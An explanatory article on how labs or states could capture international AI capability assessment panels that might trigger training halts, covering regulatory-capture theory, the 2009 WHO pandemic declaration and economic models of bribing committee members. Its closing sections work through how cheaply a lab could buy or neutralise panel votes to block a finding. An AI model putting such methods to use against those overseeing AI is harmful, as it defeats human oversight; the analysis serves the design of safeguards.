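# Capture of international AI capability assessment panels and safeguards on their composition

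## The panels that assess AI and what depends on their findings

An international AI panel is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international organisation to assess and report on evidence about artificial intelligence. The United Nations and the European Union each appointed one in the first half of 2026. Part of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, known as labs, develop these models.

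These panels are advisory and cannot order a lab to stop. But several researchers have proposed international agreements under which expert findings about a model would halt its training. States and labs have a reason to influence a body whose findings matter that much, whether through the choice of members, through money and jobs, or through control over what the members see. Such influence is usually called capture when it is deliberate and lasting. Nobody has so far shown capture at any AI panel, and the UN and EU panels are less than a year old, so the evidence on how capture happens and which safeguards work against it comes largely from older bodies in other fields.

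### Capability assessments and halt triggers

A capability assessment is a judgement of what an AI system can do, based on tests and other evidence. The tests, usually called evaluations, include standard sets of tasks and red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave harmfully. Testers with black-box access use the model as an ordinary customer would and study its answers. With grey-box or white-box access, they can examine its internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training) when access is fullest, and can train it further to see what it can then do. The abilities that matter most for safety are dangerous ones, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons or speeding up AI development.

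*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for treaties and similar arrangements, found that researchers widely regard evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, warned in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

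Scores also need interpreting. Righetti, one of the researchers whose work the review discusses, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Righetti proposes first asking what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, then designing tests that could produce it. The hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. Without evidence that strong, somebody has to decide what the scores mean, and a state or lab that gains or loses by the finding can try to influence that decision.

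A halt trigger is a capability finding that, under an agreement or a law, would stop or pause AI training. Scholefield and colleagues propose one in their "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Labs would have to submit any model above the threshold for evaluation by national AI safety institutes or other public bodies with grey-box or white-box access. These evaluations would take place during development, at intervals approved by the institutes. Accredited private firms could check the lab's security and management. If the institutes determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of human control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development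 paused. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

The institutes would thus exercise judgement both in deciding whether a model passes and in setting and revising the compute threshold that determines which models they examine. Setting the threshold is less technical than it may seem. Other international proposals in the review put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and any figure goes out of date as better algorithms get more from the same compute. Some proposals require no capability finding at the top of the scale. A treaty text by Bilge would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of test results. An interested party could then influence only the number, but the ban would stop safe models along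 with dangerous ones.

The wording of the conditional treaty leaves a gap when the institutes cannot decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They "should be convinced" that it does not, but the duty to pause arises only once they determine that it does, so neither provision covers the undecided case.

### The bodies that exist

No international panel can currently order a halt. The existing bodies vary a good deal in what they can do and in the evidence they work from.

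The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to produce one summary report a year, synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel may also write briefs on particular themes and consult outside experts. Its mandate excludes military AI. The mandate also does not provide for testing, so the panel depends on findings that others have published. The United Nations describes the panel as "not a regulatory body". The panel presents its report to governments and others at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power of enforcement either.

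Within those limits the panel has some independence. The UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and members serve in a personal capacity and must declare their interests. The panel has also been willing to speak strongly. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The panel's future is less secure, because the General Assembly may decide in 2027, at a review of the wider UN agreement on digital cooperation, whether and how it continues.

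The *International AI Safety Report* also reviews the state of the evidence and is not binding. The UK institute published it in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led it, now co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and is also a member of the EU's panel, so these bodies are less separate than their different founders suggest.

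The EU's panel is the one closest to a regulator. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a Scientific Panel to advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts on 1 June, for two-year terms. They advise on which models belong in the Act's highest class and on how to evaluate them, and they can alert the AI Office to systemic risks through what the Act calls a "qualified alert". Enforcement remains with the authorities, but an alert brings an expert finding directly to officials with legal powers, which the UN panel's annual report does not. The members draw on expertise in fields such as capability evaluation and cybersecurity. They sign a declaration of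 confidentiality before starting, which suggests that some of their evidence will not be public. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, how far people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better versions of itself.

National AI safety or security institutes test models themselves, so their evidence is more direct than a panel's, but much of it depends on labs' voluntary cooperation. By early 2025 the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes, and the EU had a comparable body. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes also share information through an international network. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network like this the authority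 to pause development, but they note, citing Ziosi and others, that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests, those that need security clearance, only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. The best-informed judge of an American model would be part of the American government, which has an interest in the outcome.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research make up the last group. They test models for dangerous abilities with whatever access the labs allow, and have no power except to persuade with their results. Stein and others, whose work the same review covers, propose limiting private auditors to high-volume, lower-risk tests with black-box access and leaving critical tests to public bodies. At least one company has since allowed outsiders more access than this. Anthropic, the US lab that makes the Claude models,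 has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but have employee-like access inside it.

Much of the evidence starts inside a lab and passes through an evaluator or an institute before a panel weighs it. An interested party could try to influence the panel's conclusion at any of those stages.

### The calls of autumn 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has recently pressed for AI assessments with more authority. In September he argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His appeal included credible, independent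 ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A first step could be agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. In the speech, summarised in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he presented the UN panel as the body that gives all countries the same evidence. A framework with baselines needs somebody to judge whether a given system meets them, and the panel is an obvious candidate for at least part of that job, although Guterres did not propose that it should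 be able to stop anything. The deadline would also fall close to the General Assembly's decision on the panel's future, so governments may settle its powers and its membership rules at about the same time.

The other call came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an outline for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. The outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of frontier development. Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that labs would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The plan would also let the government block risky training, which would amount to a halt trigger in national law whenever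 the government acted on a capability finding. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a lab could not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to keep up in the race. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", in Amodei's phrase. While the commitment is voluntary, Anthropic can decide which models do. A law would need someone else to decide, or at least a way to check the lab's answer, and a model found to advance the frontier would be subject to the full two- or three-month wait.

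It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. The agreement that President Trump and some executives reached in September relies mainly on self-regulation. The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are more inclined to legislate, but Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects that the White House may respond coolly.

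### Why a finding is worth influencing

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which gives some idea of how much is at stake. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly one and a half to two times as long, although it would restrict only one use of a model. A lab could lose its entire lead if its training were halted with no fixed end.

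A lab close to a threshold would therefore want the assessors to miss it if the lab crossed, and its home state might well want the same. Amodei argues against a general pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and a government that shares this concern will see a halt at its own leading lab as a gain for its rivals.

Those rivals have the opposite interest. If a finding stops one model, every competitor gains time on the lab that made it. If it stops all work above a certain level, labs already at that level must wait while those behind can continue until they reach it. A rival might therefore want a panel to find a crossing where there was none. It is not always obvious which outcome a lab prefers. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and "regulatory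 capture". Such critics suspect that a company may welcome alarm about AI if the resulting rules suit it.

A lab and its rival could both dispute a panel's finding without falsifying anything. A lab facing an adverse finding can correctly object that passing a biology test does not prove a model dangerous, and its rival can correctly reply that no evaluation proves a model safe. The burden of proof determines which of them benefits from the doubt. Righetti, whose work is covered in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and under that rule training continues if the panel is undecided. Miotti and Wasil, covered in the same review, would require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, in which case training stops if the panel is undecided. A lab under the first rule, or a rival under the second, could therefore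 get what it wanted from a deadlock without persuading a majority of the panel.

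## What counts as capture and what does not

Most research on capture concerns regulators, the government agencies that set and enforce rules for an industry. People have long suspected that an industry can turn its regulator to its own use. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that regulated railroads. He thought the new Interstate Commerce Commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and, as it aged, come to share the railroads' view.

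### From Stigler to a three-part test

The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a general theory in 1971. He wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that protect established firms by keeping competitors out. He recommended deducing a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses from it.

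Carpenter and Moss think this method makes capture too easy to find. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. One of their examples is a limit on cotton dust in American workplaces. An economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied, and concluded that the firms valued the cost it imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule could equally have survived through inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

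Their own definition is stricter. Capture is a result or process in which regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry brings this about by its own intent and action. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should therefore provide:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one clear enough for evidence or argument to show that it is wrong;
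- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will therefore miss some real cases, but they believe that false diagnoses are currently much more common. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry, as probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove.

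They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A weakly captured AI panel might understate some risks and still leave governments better informed than they would otherwise be. A strongly captured one would be worse than no panel, for instance if its reassurance led governments to drop their own checks. Dickinson cites capture by large technology companies as one reason to leave AI mostly to existing general law, but weak capture would not justify that conclusion.

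Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken the rules that bind them, the reverse of what Stigler described. Both kinds could occur with a halt trigger. Pressure for a lenient assessment would be corrosive capture, while a lab with a long lead might follow Stigler's pattern and seek requirements that newcomers could not afford to meet.

### When the captor is a state and the body only advises

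Carpenter and Moss allow "interest" to replace "industry" in their definition of capture, because labour unions and others can also bend regulation. A state fits the broader wording, but unlike a firm, it can claim to speak for a public. Some people equate the public interest with the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and on that view an elected government that steers its own regulator is doing its job. An international panel has no single electorate, so no one state's majority can define the public interest for it.

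The panel's mandate is a better standard. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that, for American agencies, the laws Congress has passed can stand in for the public interest, and capture is then a departure from the intent of those laws. The nearest equivalent for the UN panel is the duty in its terms of reference to synthesise existing research. A defensible account of the public interest would then be the conclusion that competent people with no stake in the matter would draw from the same evidence, stated as confidently as they would state it. The account is defeasible because other experts can dispute any particular version of that conclusion.

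However, a mandate can itself result from pressure. If one state insisted during the negotiations that a panel must ignore some kind of risk, the panel could follow its mandate perfectly and still serve that state. Judging such a case requires a standard from outside the mandate, and governments will often disagree about what that standard should be.

The shift also takes a different form, since a panel that only advises makes no rules. An interested party could change the panel's conclusion, the confidence it expresses, the questions it takes up or the date on which it reports. Such influence may matter even if no government acts on the report. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) would not count this as capture, because its definition requires a policy outcome that harms the public interest. It classifies influence on academics, think tanks and private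 evaluators as indirect, and counts it as capture only if those intermediaries then change policy. For a panel, it seems more useful to look for capture in the findings and treat their effect on governments as a separate question, because otherwise nobody could call a panel captured until policy had already harmed the public interest. Under a halt trigger, the findings and their effect would almost coincide, because the finding itself would stop the training or let it continue.

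The word "repeatedly" is harder to apply. A regulator makes hundreds of decisions, enough to show a pattern, but the UN panel produces one summary report a year, and a body with power over a halt might make very few consequential decisions. A single distorted finding is not capture in the strict sense, but it could do most of the same harm, so safeguards have to work the first time.

### Material, information and cultural capture

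Material capture works through self-interest. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book) lists the usual means besides bribery: an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funds, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Economists have formally modeled these exchanges. For a member of an AI panel, the inducement could be a consulting fee or research grant from a lab, or a promotion that the member's own government controls.

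Information capture can happen without any inducement, and a captured assessor may be honest and reason well from the information available. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how interest groups can gain control over American rulemaking by submitting more material than an agency can process. Agencies have to consider what they receive, and neither Congress nor the courts make participants filter it, so participants have good reason to send too much. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include withholding information and steering discussion towards convenient problems. Both could affect a panel that depends on labs for its evidence.

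Cultural capture affects how regulators reason. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social networks. His main case is the financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. He describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

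The experimental support for these mechanisms comes from outside regulation. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, although the groups had no real significance. In another, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players offered them more money in a bargaining game. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned officers to platoons at random. These results make it plausible that an assessor would give a familiar or admired colleague at a lab the benefit of the doubt. They do not measure how much experts would do so when they have the test results in front of them and their professional reputation depends on reading them correctly.

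Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that the effect is hard to isolate because any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes. The 2014 chapter also acknowledges that cultural capture does not always meet the strict definition. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture, which requires that firms deliberately shaped the intellectual climate for their own benefit and that the public lost by it. A shared outlook that nobody cultivated is not capture by this standard, though it may produce the same findings.

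### Errors, shared assumptions and open pressure

A panel can be badly wrong without being captured. Writing about the deregulation that preceded the financial crisis, Kwak points out that a bad outcome does not prove the decision was bad given what people knew at the time. Capability assessments are especially prone to honest error. If an ability comes to light months after an assessor failed to find it, the assessor most likely did not find the right prompt. Mistakes that always favour the same lab would deserve investigation, but repeated use of one flawed test would produce that pattern too.

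Bias can also come from the research that a panel reads. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that AI researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure, and that many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflect how capable it is. They cite a study which found that 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. A panel that synthesises published research will inherit such biases even if its members are independent. This counts as capture only if an interested party deliberately created or exploited the bias and so changed the panel's findings. Casper and colleagues believe that industries have done this before, notably over tobacco and climate change, by funding research that cast doubt on the risks.

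The same paper provides an example of a conflict of interest that falls short of capture. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 authors of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that it reflected only their personal views. Readers had good reason to want to know about those ties, but the ties do not show whether the authors would have reached a different conclusion without them, or whether any company wanted them to write the article.

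Open representation of interests is a normal part of policymaking. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about their systems that officials need to learn. A lab employee who argues the lab's case at a hearing misleads nobody about whose interests they represent. It becomes a problem when a body presents that person's judgement as independent, or hears so little from anyone else that it adopts the lab's position.

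Publicly declared pressure from a government is harder to classify. The definition does not require secrecy, so an open threat can be a means of capture. The classification depends on how the panel responds. A government that rejects a finding in public, or asks the panel to study a neglected question, leaves the panel free to stand by its evidence. The General Assembly's review of the UN panel's future is likewise ordinary oversight. But if a state announced that it would vote to close the panel unless a finding changed, and the panel then changed the finding without new evidence, that finding would meet every part of the test, and the public threat would make the capture easier to prove.

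### What experts and news reports show about AI policy

Wei and colleagues are among the few who have tried to find out how these kinds of influence operate in AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in US civil society, and four with people at European and British organisations. Nobody they approached worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

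In 15 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten mentioned influence on academic research, and nine mentioned managing information, usually by withholding it. Seven mentioned the status of technical experts and company executives, and seven mentioned influence on the media. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with material, the practice Wagner had described. Several thought movement between government and industry would become a greater problem once there were rules to enforce.

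Most of the experts did not consider US AI policy to be captured. Their main fear was that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which had been Stigler's concern. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, but preventing harm was the only one most of them shared. With so little agreement on goals, it is hard to show that a policy has moved away from the public interest.

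The counts show which items on a prepared list a small, non-random group of experts thought important, not how often each practice occurs or how well it works. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence in the United States, and their evidence dates from early 2024, before the UN and EU panels existed. They warn that capture in international institutions may look very different, so their results are only a guide to where one might look for capture of a panel.

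Later work has extended the list and tested part of it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public discussion, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or reinterpreting existing law. They also included cases in which governments adopt the industry's framing or treat private interests as public ones. This addition is useful for international panels because a state may argue a lab's case out of conviction, without prompting from the lab.

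Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their labels also required a good deal of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common until they discussed their differences. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories found through a systematic search. Many of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, are attempts at influence, and an article that reports an attempt seldom shows that it changed what a regulator did.

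Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture more directly by examining the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were using technical material to overwhelm officials, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. Instead, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters after adjusting for comment length, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their result does not rule out capture by other routes, such as the withholding of information that worried Wei's experts, which would not show up in public comments.

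### The pandemic declaration of 2009

The closest precedent for an expert finding that triggers costly action comes from public health. Margaret Chan, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), consulted an emergency committee of outside experts and on 11 June 2009 declared that a new H1N1 influenza virus had caused a pandemic. Several governments had already signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic, so manufacturers stood to gain a great deal from the declaration. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large amounts of unused vaccine.

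The WHO had kept the names of the committee's members secret, except the chair's, to shield the members from outside influence. It published the names only in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. By then Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter had reported in the medical journal BMJ that scientists who helped write earlier WHO pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies with an interest in that guidance. The WHO had not publicly disclosed these ties. Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in the decision to declare a pandemic.

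A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician and health policy expert, reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It thought the critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, that public health officials wanted to prevent disease and save lives. But it criticised the secrecy about the emergency committee's membership and the WHO's weak procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Because the WHO had convened the review, sceptics had some reason to discount its favourable findings, but little reason to discount its criticisms.

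Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the case that industry captured the WHO is incomplete. The public interest can be defined as the decision that best protected health on the information available in June 2009, and it is doubtful that the WHO departed from it. The WHO's criteria for a pandemic concerned how widely a virus had spread, and H1N1 met them. Critics could argue that the criteria should have included severity, but they would need to show that industry had kept it out. The companies had a motive, and some had paid experts who advised the WHO. Nobody showed that they made those payments to obtain the pandemic declaration, or that the payments caused it.

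Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not check any of this while the decision still mattered. The secrecy was meant to protect the committee from influence, but it made accusations of influence harder to rebut. An AI panel with power over a halt could expect the same accusations whichever way it decided.

### Open interests and sincere sympathisers

The UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened the AI for Good Global Commission in 2026, and its membership is public. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, reported, citing an Axios story, that its chairs were Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. The members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, co-founders of the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere, and officials from several governments. Benioff said the first meeting,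 due in Geneva on 8 July, would focus on AI infrastructure, faster benefits in areas such as health and education, and trust and safety.

The presence of these executives is not capture. Benioff described the commission as a meeting of people who build AI, deploy it, make policy and represent communities, so it does not claim to be disinterested. If it calls for more infrastructure, readers can take into account that Nvidia sells the chips. The commission also had no earlier, independent course for the companies to divert it from.

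Governments might mistake the commission's statements for independent science, because its first meeting was planned for the same week and city as the Global Dialogue at which the UN's scientific panel was to present its report. If companies used the commission to decide which questions the panel studied, or to get the panel to soften a finding, the panel could be captured even though the commission was openly doing what its founders intended.

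The opposite difficulty arises with a panel whose members are unpaid, own no shares in labs, take no research money from them and want no jobs there. Suppose governments ask this panel whether a model has crossed the threshold for a halt, and its members answer that it has not, because they sincerely share the labs' view that the danger is remote.

If the members formed this view through their own research, and governments chose them only for their competence, there is no capture even if they are disastrously wrong, because no interested party did anything to produce the finding. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was telling it apart from ordinary ideology, and these members' view is ordinary ideology.

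Suppose that a lab found out which experts agreed with it and persuaded governments to appoint them. The members are just as sincere as before, but an interested party has now acted deliberately. If a more varied panel would have read the same evidence as a crossing, the lab has also shifted the finding without changing anyone's mind. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a similar practice in research, where companies can support people whose convictions already suit them instead of paying others to change theirs. A rival state could do the same with experts who sincerely believe that the danger is imminent.

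In a third version, the labs spend years inviting the future members to conferences and dinners, and the members gradually adopt their hosts' outlook. This is cultural capture if the labs intended that result. But the labs would also have other reasons for the invitations, such as recruiting and exchanging ideas, and their intent might be impossible to prove.

Disclosure rules that cover only money and jobs would reveal nothing in any of the three versions. To tell the first version from the second, an investigator would need to know who proposed the members and why governments accepted them.

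## What it costs to capture a member or a majority

Capture is often a trade in which an expert who learns something damaging about a lab's model keeps quiet, and the lab gives the expert something in return. Economists have studied when such trades are worth making, mostly for factories, monopolies and legislatures. Their work is theoretical and does not concern AI panels, but it shows what makes a body of this kind cheap or expensive to corrupt.

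### When hiding a finding pays

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled a three-level organisation in which a principal cannot observe what an agent is doing and relies on a supervisor who can. For an AI panel, governments are the principal, a panel member is the supervisor and a lab is the agent.

In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the employer, who cannot judge quality. If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, the employer only has to pay the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the employer learns everything the engineer knows. If they can make private deals, the engineer reports too few faults and the two share the benefit. In this extreme case, the employer learns nothing however much it pays, and would do better not to hire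 an engineer. The employer does better if it has some other sign of quality, even a rough one, to compare with the report.

These private rewards are seldom money, because a payment would be evidence of the deal. Tirole mentions foremen who cover for their workers and get a quiet workshop in return. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent.

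Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to regulation. An agency investigates a monopoly on behalf of Congress and sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low. It can hide the proof but cannot forge it. If Congress never sees the proof, the firm keeps a profit it would otherwise lose. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The extra λ (lambda) is wasted because both sides risk punishment and because officials would rather have cash than entertainment of the same value. Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency for producing proof, if the reward is so large that the firm would have to spend more than its profit to outbid it.

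The same reasoning gives a condition for a panel with one decisive member. Let S be what the lab gains if the member hides a finding. Let k be the value to the member of each dollar the lab spends, which is 1/(1 + λ) in Laffont and Tirole's terms and therefore below 1. Let R be the dollar value of honesty to the member, which is the expected penalty for being caught plus the value the member places on reporting truthfully.

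If the lab spends x dollars, the member receives kx and will accept only if kx is greater than R. The lab must therefore spend just over R/k. It will do so only if that amount is less than S, so the member is safe only if kS is at most R.

Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 1 billion dollars, k is 0.1 and R is 2 million dollars. Then kS is 100 million dollars, fifty times R, and the lab can capture the member for R/k, or 20 million dollars. Some experts would not hide a finding for any sum, so their R has no upper limit. But the lab can choose whom to approach, so the price depends on the members with the lowest R, not on the average.

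The lab also has an advantage over a rival that wants the opposite finding. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it gains from ignorance, because the agency in their model can hide evidence but not fabricate it. By that logic, it is easier to get a panel to miss a crossing than to invent one. The advantage is probably smaller with AI, because much depends on how the assessors interpret a score, and a member can bend an interpretation either way. Opposing interests also don't necessarily cancel out. In one version of the model, environmentalists who want less production and a firm that wants more profit both gain if Congress stays uninformed, so their pressures add up.

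### Buying enough votes

A lab has to pay more people to capture a panel than to capture a single expert, but a lab that stands to gain a billion dollars could still profit from doing so. Suppose a panel of 40, the size of the one the United Nations appointed, votes on whether a model has crossed a halt threshold, and a finding needs 21 votes. If honest members would find a crossing by 24 to 16, the lab has to change only four votes to produce a tie and block the finding, which costs 80 million dollars at 20 million per member. If the lab instead needs a positive finding that its model is safe, and nobody on the panel believes it is, the lab has to capture 21 members for 420 million dollars.

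The EU's panel has a majority rule of this kind. Under its implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a qualified alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members (31 of the 60 experts). Because the rule counts all members, not just those voting, an expert who stays away has the same effect as one who votes against. A lab that wanted to prevent an alert could therefore ask a sympathetic expert to miss the meeting. R would be lower because absence is harder to punish than a false vote and the expert would probably feel less guilty about it.

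### Promises that cost almost nothing

The price of a majority can fall much further. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer offers very little for it, and a sale would cause each neighbour a serious loss. Two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if their vote is decisive.

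Each neighbour does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two both vote no or both vote yes, the neighbour can't change the result and may as well take the penny. If they split, the neighbour's vote decides the sale, but the developer then compensates that neighbour in full, on top of the penny. All three therefore vote yes. Since the vote is 3 to 0, nobody was decisive, so the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies.

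The result holds for a committee of any size and for any majority short of unanimity. Talking beforehand does not help the members unless they can make binding agreements, because each still does better by voting yes. A single owner with the same preferences would demand full compensation, so in this case the committee is easier to corrupt than an individual.

Dal Bó's main assumptions are that the outsider can see every vote and base payments on all of them together, that members care about the committee's decision but not about how they themselves vote, and that members cannot make enforceable contracts with one another. The model also has only one outsider, whose promises the members believe. If rivals make offers too, capture is no longer costless, although it can become so again if making an offer costs the rivals even a little. This matters for a halt trigger because a lab's competitors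 may have as much reason to approach the members as the lab does.

For a panel of scientists, the least realistic assumption is that members care about their own votes only for their effect on the result. When Dal Bó drops it, the outsider has to compensate a member for whatever they lose by casting the wrong vote, even if the vote changes nothing. R in the earlier example is such a loss, because a false report can bring a penalty or a bad conscience whatever the panel decides. Decisive-vote promises leave this loss in place and remove only the further protection, if any, that comes from a member's concern for the result.

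Suppose each of the 40 members has an R of 2 million dollars and would give up another 3 million to keep the panel from reaching the wrong conclusion. A lab that paid only for votes would have to offer each member favours worth 5 million to them, which would cost the lab 50 million. Capturing 21 members would then cost 1.05 billion, slightly more than the lab stands to gain. But the lab could approach 22 members, offer each 20 million in favours for the vote and promise another 30 million if the vote proves decisive. With 22 votes on its side, no single vote is decisive, so the lab pays only 440 million, less than half of what 21 votes would have cost.

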